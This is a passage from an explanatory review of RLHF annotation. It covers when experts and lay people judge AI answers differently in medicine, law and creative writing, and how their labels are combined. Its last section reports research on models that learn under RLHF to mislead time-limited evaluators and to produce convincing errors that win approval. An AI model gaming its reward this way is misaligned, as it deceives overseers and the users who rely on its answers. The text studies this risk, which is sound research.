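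Xing examined an experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices between two tilted bars, picking the one closer to a target angle. The researchers who ran it had set the angles, so the true gap was known. People's sensitivity to the same gap varied widely, with estimates of β ranging from 0.45 to 2.70.

A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about which bar was better and only 0.0001 bits about the size of the gap between them. (One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.) The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size of the gap. The average response time fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest gap.

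That is still little information per choice, and judging angles is very different from judging a legal brief. Xing suggests that response times could help distinguish a near-tie from a large difference that annotators failed to detect. The experiment doesn't establish this, because its large differences were easy to see. An annotator who can't find a flaw might hesitate as long as one facing a real tie, while someone who doesn't suspect a flaw might quickly choose the wrong answer.

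Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use response times to learn from annotators whose preferences differ. They assume that a person choosing between two options gathers noisy evidence until the evidence reaches a threshold, so quick choices indicate strong preferences. If all annotators share the same threshold, choices and response times together reveal the average preference, even when annotators are anonymous and each makes only one choice. On simulated data and on a dataset of choices between a smaller payment sooner and a larger one later, estimates from choices alone levelled off at a wrong value as data accumulated, while estimates that included response times did not.

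In the example with the dangerous error, this method could give proper weight to the experts' quick and decisive choices. But it measures how strongly people prefer what they see, so if lay annotators choose the wrong answer quickly and confidently, their mistake will count for more.

Another approach is to also ask people what they expect others to say. Asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, many people wrongly answer yes and expect most others to agree. People who know that the capital is Harrisburg answer no, but many of them also expect most others to say yes. "No" therefore gets more votes than people predicted, even if it loses the vote. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) proposed choosing the answer that is more popular than predicted. MIT News reported that this method made 21.3% fewer errors than majority voting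 across subjects that included state capitals and dermatologists' diagnoses. It can correct a mistake that most people make, but it relies on a minority who know the right answer and realise that others will get it wrong.

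## When do experts and lay people prefer different answers?

The examples so far assume that experts choose different answers because they notice errors that lay annotators miss. Studies of real people suggest this happens much more in some fields than in others. In the most useful studies, both groups compare the same outputs without knowing who or what produced them, but there are few of these.

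### General prompts

*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons between answers from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each comparison. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of comparisons, although the dataset's creators assumed that annotators within a group do not vary. The "expert preference" for about half the dataset therefore depends on how the analyst breaks ties.

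To avoid this problem, Jha focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two crowdworkers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups' labels differed on 23.6% of these comparisons. They named opposite winners on 9.2%, and in the other disagreements one group picked a winner while the other called a tie.

With only two annotators per group, some of these reversals would occur even if experts and crowdworkers were interchangeable. Suppose every annotator picks the better answer 82% of the time and nobody calls a tie. If we draw two pairs of annotators at random and keep only the comparisons where the members of each pair agree, the two pairs will pick opposite winners about 9% of the time. We therefore can't conclude from Jha's figure alone that expertise made a difference. Jha does not report whether an expert and a crowdworker disagree more often than two experts do, which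 would help answer the question.

The MT-Bench dataset gives another reason for caution. It contains votes from the researchers who built it and from experts they recruited. On 246 comparisons where each group was unanimous, the two groups picked opposite winners 8.5% of the time. This is almost as often as MultiPref's experts and crowdworkers did, even though both MT-Bench groups presumably knew the material.

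There is some evidence that experts' preferences differ systematically from crowdworkers'. Jha had three AI models, two from the Qwen family and one from Google, each judge 2,500 MultiPref comparisons. If experts and crowdworkers were interchangeable, each model should agree equally often with both. On comparisons where the model gave the same verdict when the answers were swapped, all three agreed more with the crowdworkers, by 6.9, 5.2 and 3.7 percentage points. But in Jha's preplanned main analysis, which included the inconsistent verdicts, the differences were 2.6, 4.3 and 2.2 points, and chance could explain two of them.

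Jha suggests that developers may have trained these models on crowdworkers' preferences, but could not test this. The experts' labels may also be noisier, which would lower anyone's agreement with them. Either way, a developer who reports how often an AI judge agrees with people should say who those people were, since hiring crowdworkers instead of experts could raise the figure by several points.

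Jha ranked the six models in the same order using the experts' labels as using the crowdworkers', although switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points. Each model's score averages over thousands of comparisons, so reversals in opposite directions largely cancel.

With more models in the same range, their scores would be closer together and small shifts would reorder them more often. Jha estimates the chance of at least one change in order at 28% for six evenly spaced models, 86% for ten and over 99.9% for twenty. These percentages are rough. Jha supports the first by noting that resampling the real comparisons also gives 28%, but the real models were not evenly spaced. Two were only 0.8 points apart, and Jha calculates that this pair alone had a 38% chance of swapping. Still, a stable ranking of six models does seem to be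 poor evidence that two groups agree about individual answers.

Jha conjectures that the choice of annotators matters more for reward models, which learn from individual labels, but did not train any. More data would reduce the effect only if most of the reversals are random.

### Creative writing

Trained and untrained readers differ much more clearly about creative writing. In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked writers from leading US Master of Fine Arts (MFA) programmes and three AI models to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 celebrated authors. Then 28 MFA-trained readers and 516 college-educated general readers chose between a human passage and an AI one, without knowing which was which. They made 10,920 judgements about writing quality and how well the passages matched the author's style.

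When judging quality, trained readers chose the AI text over the human text about 27% of the time, and general readers chose it about 57% of the time. The paper reports these preferences as odds ratios of 0.13 and 1.82, where values below 1 favour the human text. These ratios can make the preferences look stronger than they were, because the paper divides the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human one, which gives the square of the ordinary odds. For trained readers, the ordinary odds are the square root of 0.13, or about 36 AI choices for every 100 human ones.

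The trained readers also agreed with each other more about quality, scoring 0.41 compared with 0.08 for general readers, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They may have been better at recognising good writing, or similar programmes may have given them similar tastes. They had also written the human passages, although nobody judged their own work.

The researchers then fine-tuned one of the models, GPT-4o, separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors. When judging quality, trained readers now chose the AI passage 58% of the time, and general readers chose it 70% of the time.

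*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports what appears to be the same experiment with a smaller lay group. It used 28 trained judges and 131 lay judges. For each pair, it took the majority vote of three trained judges and, separately, of five lay judges. The table shows how often each group preferred the human passage on quality.

| AI passages | Trained judges | Lay judges | Gap |
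|---|---|---|---|
| From prompted models | 82.7% | 44.0% | 38.7 points |
| From fine-tuned models | 37.8% | 31.1% | 6.7 points |

With only 90 pairs in the fine-tuned condition, chance could explain the remaining 6.7-point gap in majority votes. But the individual judgements from the 2025 paper show that the groups still disagreed. Their gap narrowed from about 31 points to 12, and the remaining difference was statistically significant. Majority votes hide much of this difference because two groups that choose the AI text 58% and 70% of the time will both usually vote for it.

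Fine-tuning seems to have removed something that bothered trained readers but hardly bothered general readers. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the prompted passages and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Among the prompted passages, trained readers were less likely to choose those that Pangram scored as more typical of AI, while general readers showed no such aversion. Measurable features of style, mainly clichés, accounted for only 16.4% of the effect on trained readers.

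The judges' written reasons suggest that the two groups also looked for different things. Lay judges often praised a passage because it flowed well or was easier to follow. Trained judges wrote more about the narrator's voice, the characters' motives and particular images, and quoted the text more often. One trained judge praised a passage for its idiosyncratic voice, while a lay judge marked the same passage down because it had needed a second reading. But one of the trained writers, on learning that some of the passages they preferred came from AI, worried that they had been looking "primarily for just readability".

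Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno (2025), in *The Reader is the Metric*, looked for differences between expert and lay preferences in five existing datasets, with 1,471 stories and 101 readers. They measured 17 features of each story, used them to train a separate model of each reader's preferences, and found two groups of readers when they sorted them by the features that best predicted their choices. Sentence structure, vocabulary and readability mattered most to the first group, who were mostly lay readers. The range of themes, the rhythm of the sentences, rhetorical variety and emotional tone mattered more to the second group, who were mostly critics and professional writers.

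However, lay readers and critics did not judge the same stories in any of the five datasets. In one, business students compared film synopses by ordinary writers with synopses by a small AI model, and preferred the AI text 58% of the time. In another, critics and writers compared AI stories with stories from *The New Yorker*, and preferred the AI text 2% of the time. The two groups' preferences may therefore differ partly because they read different texts. The study by Chakrabarty and colleagues is better evidence that expertise itself matters, since both groups judged the same kind of passage under the same conditions.

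### Medicine

A reader can in principle judge a passage's quality from the text alone, but a medical answer can be clear and well organised and still be wrong in ways the text does not reveal.

Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, had GPT-3, an early language model, answer 150 questions from HealthTap, a website where doctors answer patients. Four physicians rated the accuracy of the AI answers. The researchers selected 30 AI answers with high ratings, 30 with low ratings and 30 answers written by HealthTap's doctors. In one experiment, 96 members of the public each assessed ten of these answers without knowing the source.

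| Type of answer | Judged valid | Trust (out of 5) | Would follow the advice (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy | 95% | 4.26 | 4.00 |
| AI, low accuracy | 87% | 4.06 | 3.85 |
| Doctor | 81% | 3.85 | 3.68 |

Participants trusted the low-accuracy answers about as much as the doctors' answers. They rated their understanding of the AI answers at about 4.5 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for the doctors' answers. Some of the doctors had written hurriedly, with misspellings and broken sentences. In a separate experiment, 98 participants tried to guess whether an answer came from a doctor or an AI, and did no better than chance.

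The results are less alarming than the paper's title suggests, because an answer could be labeled "low accuracy" without being wrong. Each physician was asked whether an answer was accurate and could say yes, maybe or no. An answer that got three maybes and one yes still counted as low accuracy, so someone who accepted it as valid was not necessarily mistaken.

Knowing which answers came from AI may also have affected the physicians' ratings. Three members of the original panel, who knew the source, rated the AI's answers lower than the doctors' on accuracy, strength and completeness. Six other physicians rated the same answers without knowing the source, and they found no significant difference between the AI's answers and the doctors' on any of these measures. The two groups were different people, so the label may not explain the whole contrast. But Shekar and colleagues relied on the original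 panel to sort the AI answers into high and low accuracy, so part of the apparent gap between public trust and medical opinion may come from physicians' distrust of AI.

*The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, measured whether people reached the right diagnosis with an AI's help. The AI's explanations raised lay people's accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and lowered it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. The participants were making diagnoses, not choosing between two answers, but the result is more direct evidence that experts resist fluent mistakes that mislead lay people.

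### Law

Lay people also tend to favour AI answers to legal questions. In *Objection Overruled!*, Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2024) showed people in the UK 18 legal problems about traffic, planning and property. Each participant saw nine answers from ChatGPT and nine from lawyers, and rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each one.

In the first experiment, 50 people who did not know the source gave ChatGPT's advice an average score of 7.23 on a nine-point scale and the lawyers' advice 6.74. Another 50 people who did know the source gave averages of 7.42 and 7.30, and the difference was not significant. In a second experiment, 78 people who did not know the source again preferred ChatGPT's advice, by 7.08 to 6.82. These differences are small. In a third experiment, 110 people could tell the two sources apart better than chance, so an inability to distinguish them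 does not explain the preference.

The answers can be hard to check. In one of the problems, a man had received a ticket under what his child called section 5(1)(a) of the "Road Traffic Offenses law". ChatGPT repeated this name and treated the offence as obstructing the road. The lawyer presumed that the ticket referred to section 5 of the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984, which concerns breaches of traffic orders for particular roads. Both answers were clear, and both advised seeing a solicitor. A lay reader would have to look up the legislation to find out which answer had identified the right offence.

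But the experiments measured willingness to act on advice, not how often the preferred advice was wrong. Lawyers' answers also aren't always better. In *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers* (Nyarko, Salinas and colleagues, 2026), 16 US law professors wrote and answered 40 questions about contract law, then judged 2,918 comparisons between professors' and AI answers without knowing the source. The AI answers won 75% of the comparisons. Professors flagged 3.5% of AI answers as harmful, compared with 12.1% of their colleagues' answers. According to Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study*, "harmful" meant bad for a student's learning, and the researchers matched the AI answers to the length and structure of the human ones.

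It is tempting to put the two results together and conclude that experts favour AI answers in law even more than lay people do. The studies cannot support this, because they differ in almost everything except the field:

- The lay participants judged advice on a person's own legal problem under UK law. The professors judged explanations of the kind that first-year students ask for in US contracts courses.
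- The lay participants rated one answer at a time by their willingness to act on it. The professors compared answers as teaching, so an average of 7.23 out of 9 and a win rate of 75% are not on a common scale.
- Schneiders and colleagues used GPT-4o. The professors judged answers from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM, as the ABA Journal's *Artificial intelligence is better tutor than law profs, new study finds* reports.
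- The human competition differed too. In the UK study, three unpaid lawyers wrote brief advice, and the researchers then cut their restatements of the case.

For a direct comparison, lay people and lawyers would need to judge the same pairs of answers, ideally with a separate check of which answers were legally correct. The two studies do show that we can't measure lay annotators' errors by counting how often they prefer an AI's answer to an expert's, because the experts in the contracts study usually preferred the AI's answer too.

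### Conditions for divergence

The studies differ in how directly they compare the two groups.

| Study | Expert judges | Lay judges | Did both groups judge the same outputs? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jha, MultiPref | 2 per comparison | 2 per comparison | Yes |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues | 28 | 516 | Yes |
| Marco and colleagues | 13, plus 10 literature students | 78 | No |
| Shekar and colleagues | 10 | About 300 | Yes, but on different scales |
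| Schneiders and colleagues | None | 288 | No |
| Nyarko and colleagues | 16 | None | No |

Marco and colleagues describe a reader as someone who adds up a text's features, giving each a weight. This also helps to explain when two groups will prefer different answers. Suppose answers vary in substance, such as whether they state the law correctly, and in surface quality, such as fluency and organisation. In this invented example, experts give both a weight of 1, while lay annotators give surface quality a weight of 1 but substance only 0.2. For each group, the log-odds of choosing answer A over answer B are the sum of the weighted differences between the two answers.

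| Difference between the answers | Experts choose A | Lay annotators choose A |
|---|---|---|
| A is 2 points better in substance and 1 point better on the surface | 95% | 80% |
| A is 2 points better in substance only | 88% | 60% |
| A is 2 points better in substance, B is 1 point better on the surface | 73% | 35% |
| B is 1 point better on the surface only | 27% | 27% |

Most experts and most lay annotators prefer different answers only in the third row. More generally, if nobody counts a good feature against an answer, the two majorities can differ only when each answer is better in some respect and the groups weigh those respects differently. So lay annotators who miss most errors will still choose correctly when the more accurate answer is also more fluent. This may be common when one model is better than another all round, and it could partly explain why MultiPref's two groups ranked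 the six models identically.

Lay annotators may give little weight to substance because its flaws take a lot of effort to check. The traffic ticket is an example, and the diagnosis study is the best evidence that such errors change lay people's judgements when the explanation is fluent. If the effort of checking is the cause, telling annotators about the error should change their choice.

Experts and lay people may also apply different criteria to features that both can see. The lay judge disliked having to reread a passage whose voice the trained judge admired. Pointing out the voice might not have changed the lay judge's mind, and it isn't obvious that it should have, since a developer may want readable prose. It can be hard to tell whether two judges have different criteria or one of them has missed something, because training teaches people both to notice features and to care about them.

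Experts and lay people can weigh qualities differently and still choose the same answer. Fine-tuning brought the majority votes of trained and general readers on creative writing into agreement, probably because it improved the AI passages in ways that trained readers cared about while general readers continued to like them. The two groups still differed in how strongly they preferred the AI text, which suggests that their criteria had not fully converged.

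The surface features that lay people prefer also vary with the task. Lay judges of fiction liked passages that were easy to follow. But the researchers wrote in Stuff that the legal advice lay people favoured used more complex language than the lawyers' advice, and that this might partly explain the preference. Complex language may make legal advice sound authoritative but make a story tiring to read. Penalising complex language to correct for lay annotators' tastes would therefore work only in some fields.

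MultiPref does not support the idea that experts and lay people disagree mainly on close calls. Jha divided the comparisons into thirds by how far apart the two models were in overall quality. The groups' labels differed on 48.1% of comparisons between the most closely matched models, 50.3% in the middle third and 51.4% between the models furthest apart. (These rates are higher than 23.6% because they include comparisons on which members of the same group disagreed with each other.) If the disagreements were ordinary Bradley-Terry errors, they should have become less common as the difference in quality grew.

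Perhaps the better models' answers were often stronger in substance but less polished, or the reverse, so a larger overall difference did not bring the groups closer together. But Jha measured the difference between models rather than between the two answers that annotators saw, and a better model can easily give the worse answer to a particular question. The best and worst of the six models were also only about 20 percentage points apart in win rate. To find out whether experts and crowdworkers disagree mainly on close calls, researchers would need a measure of each answer's quality that came from neither group.

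## Whose judgement should count when people disagree?

A measure of quality independent of both experts and lay people could settle disagreements about facts, but not about how much risk a patient should accept to avoid an operation. Nor can a developer simply adopt the experts' view, because experts may not share one. Jha found that the two experts on each MultiPref comparison disagreed half the time. Liu and colleagues point out that a developer has to decide, before fitting anything, whether the reward should represent an average person, a particular group or each individual.

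### Extension, evidence and authority

Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that developers rarely say what they want annotators' judgements for. In the role Coyne calls extension, annotators stand in for designers who lack the time to judge everything themselves, so the designers can overrule any label they disagree with. In the evidence role, annotators know something the designers don't, such as whether a dose is safe or what a community finds offensive. In the authority role, annotators decide on behalf of the public, and designers have a reason to accept the decision even if they think it is mistaken.

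| Role | Whom to recruit | What agreement means | How to combine labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | People who judge as the designers would | Annotators have learned the designers' standard | Majority label |
| Evidence about a fact | People with the relevant knowledge | Annotators may have found the truth | Majority label |
| Evidence about a community's views | A representative sample | Little, since real views differ | Keep the percentages |
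| Authority | A random, representative sample | Little, since representatives may differ | A rule that the public could accept as fair |

Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they were aligning their model to their own preferences, and they chose annotators partly for agreement with them, which is extension. Bai and colleagues let crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant, which Coyne classes as evidence.

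A developer who recruits a representative sample and then removes everyone who disagrees with the company no longer has a representative sample. If vague instructions ask only which answer is more harmful, one annotator may apply company policy while another follows their own conscience. Coyne also warns that a company could claim to defer to the public or to experts while keeping control, and so appear less responsible for the result than it is.

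Coyne accepts agreement as a check on factual labels, but annotators who share an error will agree too.

### An answer about cancer surgery

Suppose a patient with cancer low in the rectum asks whether they need surgery. The operation removes the rectum and leaves a permanent colostomy, an opening in the abdomen through which waste passes into a bag. Answer A recommends the operation, and answer B recommends treatment without it. Both put the tumour's chance of growing back within five years without surgery at 10%, a figure invented for this example.

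Whether the 10% figure is correct is a factual question, so the developer should ask oncologists. Patients are better placed to judge whether the explanation is clear, because they have to follow it. But people can think they understand something when they don't, so asking patients to explain the risk in their own words would be safer than asking them for a rating.

That leaves the choice between A and B. *Differences between physician and patient preferences for cancer treatments* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 37 studies, including a Canadian study of this operation. Physicians in that study would forgo surgery if the risk of regrowth was at most 5%, while patients would accept a risk of up to 20%. At 10%, a typical physician would therefore prefer A and a typical patient B, even if they agreed on every fact.

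Physicians can't correct for this by assuming that patients are always more willing to take risks. In a Dutch study of endometrial cancer from the same review, physicians would accept surgery without radiotherapy if the risk of recurrence was up to 10%, but patients would accept it only if the risk was up to 2%.

Physicians may do better when asked to predict patients' preferences than when asked to state their own. *Evaluating the concordance of physician judgments and patient preferences on AIDS/HIV therapy* reports that physicians' predictions largely matched what patients had said in an earlier study. In Coyne's terms, these physicians were giving evidence about a community's views.

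The authority role doesn't quite fit the choice between A and B, because a majority vote should not decide how much risk one patient takes. A representative sample of the public could, however, reasonably decide whether chatbots should recommend treatments at all. Physicians and patients who disagree about A and B might both prefer a third answer that explains the two options and asks what matters most to the patient.

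### Recombining the scores

Coyne recommends splitting annotation into dimensions like these, each with its own annotators, instructions and way of combining labels. Collecting labels separately for each dimension is feasible. *LexReward* (2026) describes training a Bradley-Terry reward model for each of three aspects of legal answers and then merging them into one model.

Standard training eventually needs a single score for each answer. For example, oncologists might give one answer 9 out of 10 for accuracy while patients give it 4 for clarity, and a second answer might get 6 for accuracy and 8 for clarity.

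| Rule for combining the scores | First answer | Second answer | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 6.5 | 7.0 | Second |
| 70% accuracy, 30% clarity | 7.5 | 6.6 | First |
| The lower of the two scores | 4 | 6 | Second |
| Accuracy first, clarity only to break ties | 9 | 6 | First |

Researchers have tried several such rules. *MINT* (2026) uses the lower of two scores, so a high score on one dimension cannot make up for a low score on the other. *RewardAnything* (2025) reports that listing goals for a reward model without saying how they interact can make its judgements worse, while giving the goals an explicit order, such as accuracy before brevity, helps.

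Learning the weights from data can bring the expertise problem back. In *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025), the weights reflect how closely each attribute tracks annotators' overall choices. If lay annotators made those choices and missed most factual errors, accuracy would get a low weight even if experts had measured it carefully. A fixed set of weights may also be wrong in principle. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) treats the importance of each dimension as changing from one comparison to the next.

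Scores from separate Bradley-Terry models also lack a common scale, because each model recovers only the product of β and the reward gap. Suppose oncologists judge accuracy with a β of 0.5 and patients judge clarity with a β of 2. A one-point gap in accuracy becomes a fitted gap of 0.5, and a one-point gap in clarity becomes 2. Adding the two scores would make clarity count four times as much as accuracy, although nobody chose that weighting.

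Coyne admits that the proposal leaves the weights undecided, but replies that any single reward contains weights, including one fitted to overall preferences. This is a good reply to someone who prefers the usual method, but the developer must still decide who should set the weights. Coyne suggests asking again, for this decision, whether it calls for extension, evidence or authority.

The developer may not have to fix the weights for the patient's trade-off in advance. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes learning a separate reward for each objective and training a system that takes the weights as an input. A patient could then say how much they want to avoid surgery. Letting users lower the weight on accuracy in the same way would be unwise.

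### Three psychiatrists and 360 answers

Experts may disagree even about a single dimension. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 answers that four AI models gave to invented messages about mental health. After practising together for 90 minutes, the psychiatrists used eight five-point scales, two for safety and six for quality.

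The main measure of agreement was the intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings reflects real differences between the answers. It ranged from 0.087 for boundaries (how clearly an answer conveyed the AI's limits) to 0.295 for active listening. The researchers classed anything below 0.40 as poor agreement, so agreement was poor on every scale. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raised the range to 0.223–0.556. The psychiatrists disagreed most on answers about hallucinations and suicidal thoughts and least on answers about ADHD.

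In interviews, psychiatrist A said the first concern was whether an answer could hurt someone. B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help. C stressed cultural context and gave high marks for boundaries only if the AI said explicitly that it was an AI and not a professional. C gave 332 of the 360 answers a 2 for boundaries, including 163 of the 170 that A had given a 4.

Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists had different clinical philosophies, which more calibration would not reconcile. The interviews support this, but the wording of the scale probably contributed to the disagreement. An answer could earn a 4 for boundaries only if it clearly stated the AI's role and recommended professional care where warranted. C insisted on the statement, while A accepted answers that suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy. If the researchers had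 asked about the two features separately, the psychiatrists might have agreed on which answers had them and disagreed only about how much the missing statement mattered.

Of the three, C saw the least potential harm in the answers, although the researchers write that C saw the most. C's averages were 4.73 and 4.78 on harm scales where 5 means no harm. These scores make it harder to attribute C's ratings to a generally stricter philosophy.

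Another statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 when agreement is at chance level, and it was −0.203 for boundaries. A constant difference in strictness between psychiatrists can make alpha negative. Such a difference would cancel out in pairwise comparisons, so the study may overstate the disagreement that RLHF would face. Jafari and colleagues instead take the negative alpha to mean that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others scored low, but the positive intraclass correlation suggests that the psychiatrists did not rank the answers in opposite orders.

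Clinicians have agreed much more on narrower questions. In *Beyond the Flag* (2026), three psychiatrists sorted 20 posts into four levels of suicide risk and never differed by more than one level. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (Bentley, Belli and colleagues, 2026), clinicians rated 90 simulated conversations using a form with 30 items about specific chatbot behaviour. Three clinicians rated each conversation, and alpha was 0.77. They were unanimous on about 75% of ratings, but the most common disagreement was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". The clinicians all worked for one company, Spring Health, and received feedback during the study, which may have made their standards more alike.

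Experts may also disagree because they lack information. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians of whether AI answers met written criteria. Physicians disagreed on 28.0% of cases where the question was ambiguous or lacked context, 13.4% where only the medicine itself was uncertain and 13.2% where neither problem applied. These differences explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, but they suggest that developers should supply missing context before concluding that experts have irreconcilable values.

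### Does the average represent anyone's standard?

When Psychiatrist A rated an answer 4 for boundaries and Psychiatrist C rated it 2, the average was 3, a rating neither had given. On their scale, a 3 means the answer has a partial disclaimer but is still slightly too directive.

An average of experts' judgements can be useful even if none of them agrees with it. If three oncologists estimate a risk at 5%, 12% and 16%, the average of 11% may well be closer to the truth than most of their estimates, because all three are estimating the same quantity. A and C seem to have been applying different standards, so their average doesn't estimate anything. It might still be a fair compromise, but the developer would have to defend it as a compromise and could not present it as the experts' finding.

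Training on the average may not even produce a compromise. Suppose adding "I am an AI, not a professional" raises C's rating and leaves A's unchanged. The sentence then raises the average rating of every answer, so the system follows C's standard completely. This does little harm if A really is indifferent. But if the sentence makes some people close the chat, it works against B's aim of getting them to seek help.

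### Answers without a settled preference

Some disagreements may not reflect preferences that could be combined. *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) draws on research showing that people often answer survey questions on which they have no opinion. Such answers are called non-attitudes. In other cases, people construct a preference from whatever the question brings to mind, so different wording produces a different answer.

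Ghafouri and colleagues propose four checks on whether an annotator's preference is stable:

- Ask the same question again later.
- Reword it without changing its meaning.
- Change the order in which the options appear.
- Compare the person's answers to different questions that involve the same value.

These checks don't detect differences in interpretation. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean informative will pass, and so will someone who always takes it to mean comforting.

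In PRISM, one person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on different occasions. In PluriHarms, a dataset of ratings of how harmful requests are, one person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a reworded version. In 16.7% of cases where the same person rated two requests that the researchers considered equivalent, the ratings differed by more than 30 points.

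This is good evidence that unstable answers occur, but weak evidence about how common they are in RLHF. The 16.7% comes from only three pairs of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues classified 57% of 44 repeated PRISM ratings as non-attitudes, but they selected those 44 because the scores differed by at least 15 points. Both datasets also use 100-point scales, and someone who rates an answer 60 one day and 80 the next might still choose it over the same alternative both times.

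Removing the less consistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of PluriHarms requests, because the more consistent ones gave higher harm ratings. The new verdicts weren't necessarily better, since the consistency check may favour severe annotators. Someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous forced choices cannot show whether annotators are wavering, firmly divided or indifferent. The table gives the extreme cases for an even split between two answers.

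| Cause of the even split | Two people disagree | One person changes their answer when asked again | People choose "no preference" if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone wavers between the answers | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Two camps have firm, opposite views | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Nobody has a preference | 50% | 50% | 100% |

Repeated questions and a "no preference" option together distinguish all three cases. The proof assumes people answer afresh each time, but real annotators may remember their first choice and repeat it. Saravanan and colleagues tested the method only on simulated data.

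A stable answer can still be wrong. A doctor who always confuses the same two probabilities would pass every consistency check.

### How far to defer to experts

The best argument for deferring to experts on more than facts is that people need to understand their options before they can have a useful preference between them. A patient who wrongly believes that a regrown tumour is always fatal may choose surgery and then change their mind when an oncologist corrects them. Experts have also seen how earlier patients fared after the same choice. If lay preferences change with the wording of a question, an experienced physician's steadier judgement may seem a better guide.

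But a physician who always recommends surgery at a 10% risk of regrowth is applying a physician's tolerance for risk. *Trade-offs between overall survival and side effects* makes the same distinction for breast cancer, where professionals know more about treatments and patients know their own values and priorities. The oncologist can correct the patient's beliefs about treatment and then leave the choice to the patient.

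The choice of experts can also decide whose interests prevail. Jafari and colleagues note that an AI that quickly ends a conversation and refers people elsewhere may fail people with no other support, while one that is slow to do so may fail people in a crisis. Patients, carers and community health workers might weigh these harms differently from psychiatrists. On matters of taste, such as whether a chatbot should sound excited or neutral, Coyne would generally let the company decide, since there is no correct answer for an expert to find.

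Facts and values are sometimes hard to separate. Coyne gives the example of whether an AI should say who won the 2020 US election or refuse to answer. The question has a correct answer, but Coyne assigns the decision to representatives of the public because a refusal raises questions of democratic legitimacy. This seems risky, since a majority could vote to withhold a true statement. It would be safer to let the public help decide which subjects a system discusses, but not what it presents as true.

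## What happens when a model is trained to please evaluators who miss its errors?

A reward fitted to mistaken judgements is already wrong, and training a model on it can make the consequences much worse. If annotators overrate a certain kind of mistake, outputs containing it score highly, and training makes them more common.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish three quantities that can come apart during training:

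- The intended reward, such as whether a program really works.
- Human approval, which is whether a person with limited time or knowledge judges the program to be correct.
- The learned proxy, which is the score from a reward model that imitates human approval.

Training raises the proxy directly. If the proxy rises but approval doesn't, people can tell that the outputs are bad and reject them. For example, a model trained to score well on an automatic measure of summary quality wrote barely readable summaries. It is more dangerous if approval also rises but the intended reward doesn't, because the developer sees an improvement that isn't real. Spot checks may not reveal the problem, since the developer can miss the same errors as the evaluators.

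How far the quantities separate depends partly on how hard the training pushes towards high scores. In theory, RLHF with the usual penalty multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(k × score), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The number k measures optimisation pressure, and a weaker penalty means a higher k. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use this formula in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to study the effects of training.

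Suppose 60% of a model's answers are correct, 30% are obviously wrong and 10% are wrong in a way that annotators miss. Annotators approve of everything except the obvious mistakes. The reward model gives correct answers 1 point, obvious mistakes 0 and missed mistakes 1.5. The missed mistakes score highest, perhaps because they sound more certain.

| Optimisation pressure k | Correct | Obviously wrong | Convincingly wrong | Approved |
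|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (before training) | 60% | 30% | 10% | 70% |
| 2 | 66% | 4% | 30% | 96% |
| 5 | 33% | under 1% | 67% | over 99% |

Light training helps because it removes obvious mistakes. Under heavier training, approval keeps rising while correctness falls to about half its original level.

Training can make a model worse when annotators prefer its errors, which is why correctness falls in this example. If the annotators only failed to notice the convincing mistakes, so that these answers also scored 1, heavy training would leave 86% of answers correct and 14% convincingly wrong. The missed errors would limit how much the model could improve.

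### An experiment with time-limited evaluators

Wen and colleagues tested whether RLHF widens the gap between approval and correctness. In their reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words) and argued for its choice. In their programming task, a model wrote Python programs. The gold labels, which are reference answers from a more trusted source, came from people with no time limit in the reading task and from an average of 34 tests per problem in the programming task.

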